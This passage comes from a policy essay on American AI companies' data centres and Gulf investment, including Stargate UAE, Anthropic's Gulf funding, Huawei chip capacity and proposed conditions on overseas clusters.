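The project fits the first two parts of the definition reasonably well, since people in the UAE will still have the global ChatGPT, subject to local law, and can choose rival products. It fits the third part badly. The published terms of Stargate UAE contain nothing to stop the Emirati government from using AI to tighten its hold on power, so "democratic" here mostly describes where the supplier comes from.

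OpenAI has a more modest and more convincing argument. An Emirati with ChatGPT probably gets franker answers on most subjects than one who can only use a model trained to follow Chinese censorship rules. But OpenAI could offer ChatGPT to Emiratis from a data centre in Europe.

### Anthropic's customers and investors

In September 2025 Anthropic barred any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from countries it does not serve from using its services. The ban covers such companies' overseas operations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025). Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* argues that authoritarian governments can legally compel firms under their control to share data or help intelligence services, wherever those firms operate. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars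 Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports that an executive put the cost in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". If that means $200 million to $300 million, it equals 4 to 7 per cent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue.

The same reasoning would apply to an Emirati state-owned company. Yet Anthropic's ownership rule excludes a Chinese-owned company in Singapore but does not stop G42 from buying access to Claude, because Anthropic serves the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Like BIS's headquarters test, the rule matches rivalry with China more closely than repression.

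Two months before the ban, WIRED published a leaked message in which Dario Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He conceded that this would probably enrich "dictators" and called it a real downside. The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes his view that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" is a difficult principle for running a business. According to Liberal.gr, he thought the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and that without it Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier. He objected to giving authoritarian governments the AI supply chain, which they could use to gain military dominance or put pressure on democracies, but he thought a limited, purely financial investment would avoid that.

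Amodei expected people to call this hypocritical, and they had reason to. In a 2024 essay he wrote that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. That same year, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its stake of nearly 8 per cent in Anthropic, the company refused Saudi money on national security grounds. An Emirati company bought most of those shares for about $500 million, so a Gulf investor already owned part of Anthropic more than a year before the message.

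Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reports that Qatar's sovereign fund joined three successive Anthropic funding rounds, beginning in September 2025. EnterpriseAM reports that Abu Dhabi's MGX co-led the February 2026 round, and Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports that MGX also joined the next one.

Gulf funds' stakes in Anthropic are probably small. Before the February round, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic's $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported talks over an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in that round, so even $1 billion would have bought only about 0.26 per cent. The S-1 gives no figure for any Gulf fund, because none holds the 5 per cent at which American rules require disclosure. EnterpriseAM found that the filing mentions the Gulf only in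 explaining where the shares can be marketed, so prospective shareholders cannot learn from it how much of Anthropic belongs to Gulf governments.

### If American companies refuse, will China supply the Gulf?

For large clusters, the evidence so far is against this argument. Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year and would deliver most or all of them inside China, according to *Huawei to produce no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025* (2025). A month later Huawei was offering "low thousands" of an older chip, the Ascend 910B, to the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. Advisor Perspectives' *Huawei Seeks AI Chip in Middle East* (2025) compares this with Gulf deals for well over a million Nvidia and AMD chips. Huawei had found limited interest and closed no deals, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Huawei Seeks to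 Export Ascend 910B AI Chips to Middle East*.

Huawei's production still looks small. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates Huawei will produce 1 to 2 per cent as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. The institute puts American production at about 6.89 million B300-equivalents, so Huawei's would be 69,000 to 138,000. A gigawatt site holds roughly 350,000 Blackwell chips. Even if Huawei sent its entire output for the year to Stargate UAE, it would fill between a fifth and two-fifths of the site's first gigawatt.

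Phillips-Robins and colleagues give the same range for 2026, but they draw partly on the same research, so their estimate only weakly confirms it. Huawei does not publish its output, and the true figure could be higher, but it would have to be several times higher to change the conclusion.

The longer term is less certain, because a data centre built now may operate into the late 2030s. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* projects that the best American chips will be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by 2027, up from about five times. But Kessler warned against complacency, since China is investing heavily in chip production.

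China can also supply AI technology to the Gulf without exporting a frontier cluster. Huawei's cloud division has operated in Saudi Arabia since September 2023, according to EnterpriseAM, and governments can download Chinese open-weight models for free. A few thousand older Huawei chips would be enough to run a large surveillance system. American refusal would therefore deny the Gulf a frontier cluster for some years, but would do much less to stop a government from watching its people.

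A more realistic worry for OpenAI is that another American company would take its place in Abu Dhabi. Microsoft or xAI might well want the capacity. This weakens the case for OpenAI refusing alone and strengthens the case for a rule that binds every American developer.

### Power, speed and capital

Developers do have trouble finding power at home. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* reports that data centres used 4.4 per cent of American electricity in 2023, a share that forecasters expect to triple by 2028, while permits and grid connections lag behind. Public opposition is also growing. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, cites a Gallup poll in which 70 per cent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area. In another survey, local opposition rose from 49 to 61 per cent in four months.

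The Gulf can relieve some of this pressure, but it generates too little electricity to replace the American grid. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the six Gulf monarchies' combined electricity production at just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, compared with about 4,300 in the United States. They cite a forecast that AI data centres will need more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. A constant demand of 100 gigawatts would come to 876 terawatt-hours a year, more than the Gulf monarchies' entire 2023 output. The planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi would use about 5 per cent of that output at full load.

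The financial advantage was modest even before the war. In the researchers' model, a 100-megawatt site in the UAE was worth 3.5 per cent more over its lifetime than the same site in the United States. A short war makes the UAE site worth 1.7 per cent less than the American one, and a long war makes it worth 7.8 per cent less. Raising revenue by 5 per cent adds 8.5 per cent to a site's value, so a developer gains more from a slightly better product than from a faster building permit.

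If American projects slipped by a year, the United States would fall behind Finland and Canada as well as the UAE. LCRS Politica's *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* lists Finland and Canada, along with Australia and Norway, as more reliable places to find energy. Anthropic's Norwegian contract shows that at least one frontier developer can turn to one of these countries, though the contract meets only a small part of the company's needs.

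Money crosses borders more easily than electricity, so a developer can take Gulf money without building in the Gulf, as Anthropic has done. In the May 2025 framework, the UAE promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as those in the UAE. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, describes American sites that Anthropic will rent from two other foreign investors, the Australian firm Macquarie and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, which will own them.

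It is doubtful that Anthropic needs Gulf money. The blogger Zvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that by the end of June 2026 the company had raised $141.1 billion and held about $131.7 billion, or 93 per cent, in cash and short-term investments. Four American firms led its $65 billion funding round. Amodei could not have known this in July 2025, when Anthropic was much smaller and he predicted that it would struggle without Gulf capital. His prediction looks weaker now, though the company has since committed about $450 billion to cloud contracts. OpenAI may have less choice about taking Gulf money, because its building plans are larger.

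### Influence in both directions

Supporters of engagement argue that it gives American companies influence over how the Gulf uses AI. The American government did gain influence over the use of Chinese equipment, since G42 gave up Huawei to get American chips. There is no comparable evidence of American influence over repression.

Some supporters of building in the Gulf also acknowledge that it gives Gulf governments influence of their own. The Middle East Institute's *AI, the Gulf, and the US* welcomes the region as an "external accelerator" for American AI, and observes that Gulf governments expect computing power to add to the bargaining power they have from oil. Marks, in *The Landlord Question*, describes Saudi interest in a compute exchange that could shape long-term prices, as OPEC does for crude. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*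 (2026) warns that dependence on overseas data centers would be hard to undo because large clusters are so expensive to move.

A host state's leverage over a developer depends on the developer's alternatives. OpenAI has announced at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems and another 10 of chips designed with Broadcom. If it builds all of that, one gigawatt in Abu Dhabi will be about 5 per cent of the total, and OpenAI could survive losing it. If half of the plans fail, the share will be about 10 per cent. A developer that also relied on the region for its next funding round would find it even harder to refuse a request.

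Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both MGX and G42. MGX's votes matter little at Anthropic, where a single special share gives the founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters. According to WIRED, Amodei wrote that the prospect of future investment could still give Gulf funds "soft power" and make their demands harder to resist. He proposed seeing how much money Anthropic could raise without conditions and holding firm if investors asked for any.

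There is no public case of a Gulf fund using its shares to change a developer's decision. This is only modest reassurance, because private pressure would leave little evidence. The closest example of a Gulf government shaping a developer's product is the planned Emirati version of ChatGPT, where the government is acting as a customer.

### Scarce chips and company promises

Critics also object that every chip in the Gulf is one fewer in the United States. LCRS Politica argues that American companies are already trying to buy every chip they can find. The loss is small at the approved volumes, since the 70,000 chips that the US government approved for G42 and Humain in 2025 equal about 1 per cent of the Institute for Progress's estimate of American production in 2026. Filling the whole 5-gigawatt campus with Blackwells would take about 1.75 million chips, or a quarter of that production, but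 the demand would be spread over several years.

The chips OpenAI uses in Abu Dhabi are outside the United States but still serve an American company. Critics also assume that chips are the main shortage, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, describing power as the company's biggest problem. If chips would otherwise sit idle for lack of electricity, using them in the Gulf takes little computing capacity away from American developers. The critics' argument depends on chips being scarce and the developers' argument on power being scarce, so each weakens the other.

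Anthropic's record gives little reason to expect that one developer's refusal will lead others to refuse. It turned down Saudi money in 2024, but OpenAI and xAI still made deals in the Gulf, and Anthropic itself changed course the following year. According to WIRED, Amodei wrote in the leaked message that he had failed to prevent a race to the bottom in which companies gained by moving closer to the Middle East. Similarly, in February 2025 Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, and its executives cited global competition over AI.

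Some promises still have value despite these cases. Anthropic banned Chinese-owned customers and accepted the lost revenue, and it has not announced a cluster of its own in the Gulf. But the ban also suited American policy, and it hurt companies that a developer close to the US government had reasons to avoid anyway. Refusing Gulf capital would have helped Anthropic's competitors, and Anthropic dropped its refusal within about a year.

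### Judgements of value

Better figures would not settle every disagreement. Refusing a contract would probably not reduce surveillance in Abu Dhabi by much, which matters to someone who judges the contract only by its results. But a person who thinks a company should not enrich a government that jails its critics can accept this and still refuse. Amodei takes a middle position in his message, treating the enrichment of dictators as a harm that benefits can outweigh.

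People also disagree about whose interests come first. The American debate is mostly about the US lead over China, which a well-guarded cluster in Abu Dhabi may not threaten. But the same security would not protect an Emirati dissident from the government, which could rent or buy some of the chips. People who agree that a frontier model is unlikely to be stolen may still disagree about how much commercial gain would justify the risk.

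### Conditions for building

Supporters and critics of Gulf clusters have proposed several of the same conditions, for different reasons. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) supports further partnership with the UAE and Saudi Arabia if safeguards prevent them from overtaking the United States in compute. Brookings has begun a nine-month project to establish which workloads can go to which countries and under what conditions, but its opening paper, from August, does not yet answer that. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, funds the project, so readers have reason to check how later papers treat sites like Google's own in Saudi Arabia.

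| Condition | Precedent or proposal | What it would limit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference only | Brookings' division by workload | Exposure of unreleased models | Modern training includes a great deal of inference |
| American operators | Amodei's January 2026 essay; the Qatar deal | Misuse by a local operator | The host's police can overrule them |
| Cap on compute abroad | AI Diffusion Rule: 25 per cent outside the top tier, 7 per cent in one middle-tier country | Dependence on a host | Outsiders cannot check it without published figures |
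| Public reporting | Human rights groups' requests to cloud companies | Unnoticed changes in owners, customers or use | Secret government orders would stay secret |

An "inference only" rule is hard to define because training can now include inference. Developers improve models partly by having them attempt millions of problems, scoring the attempts and adjusting the weights to favour what worked. Generating the attempts is inference and uses much of the computing power involved, so an operator could obey the rule while running an unreleased model. A ban on unreleased weights at the site would be clearer, and the developer could check compliance against its own record of where its weights are.

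A cap on the share of a company's computing capacity in any one country directly limits its dependence on that country. Under the old 7 per cent limit, a company would need about 14.3 gigawatts in total before it could place one gigawatt in the UAE. OpenAI would meet that threshold if it built everything it has announced, but not if it opened the Abu Dhabi site first. The cap has to be measured against working capacity, because almost any site is a small share of what a company plans to build.

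Public reporting would be the least burdensome measure. Each year a developer could disclose its computing capacity in every country, who owns the chips, what share of the company foreign governments own and, where the law allows, how many orders for user data it received. This would not restrain a host government, but it would let customers, employees and legislators see a developer's dependence growing before it became too expensive to reverse.

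None of these conditions would by itself stop the host state's security services from using the cluster; that would take a ban on them as customers. A single developer that insisted on a ban might lose the site to a rival, but BIS could impose one on everyone by making it a condition of Humain's next licence and of any renewal of G42's approval after 6 April 2027.
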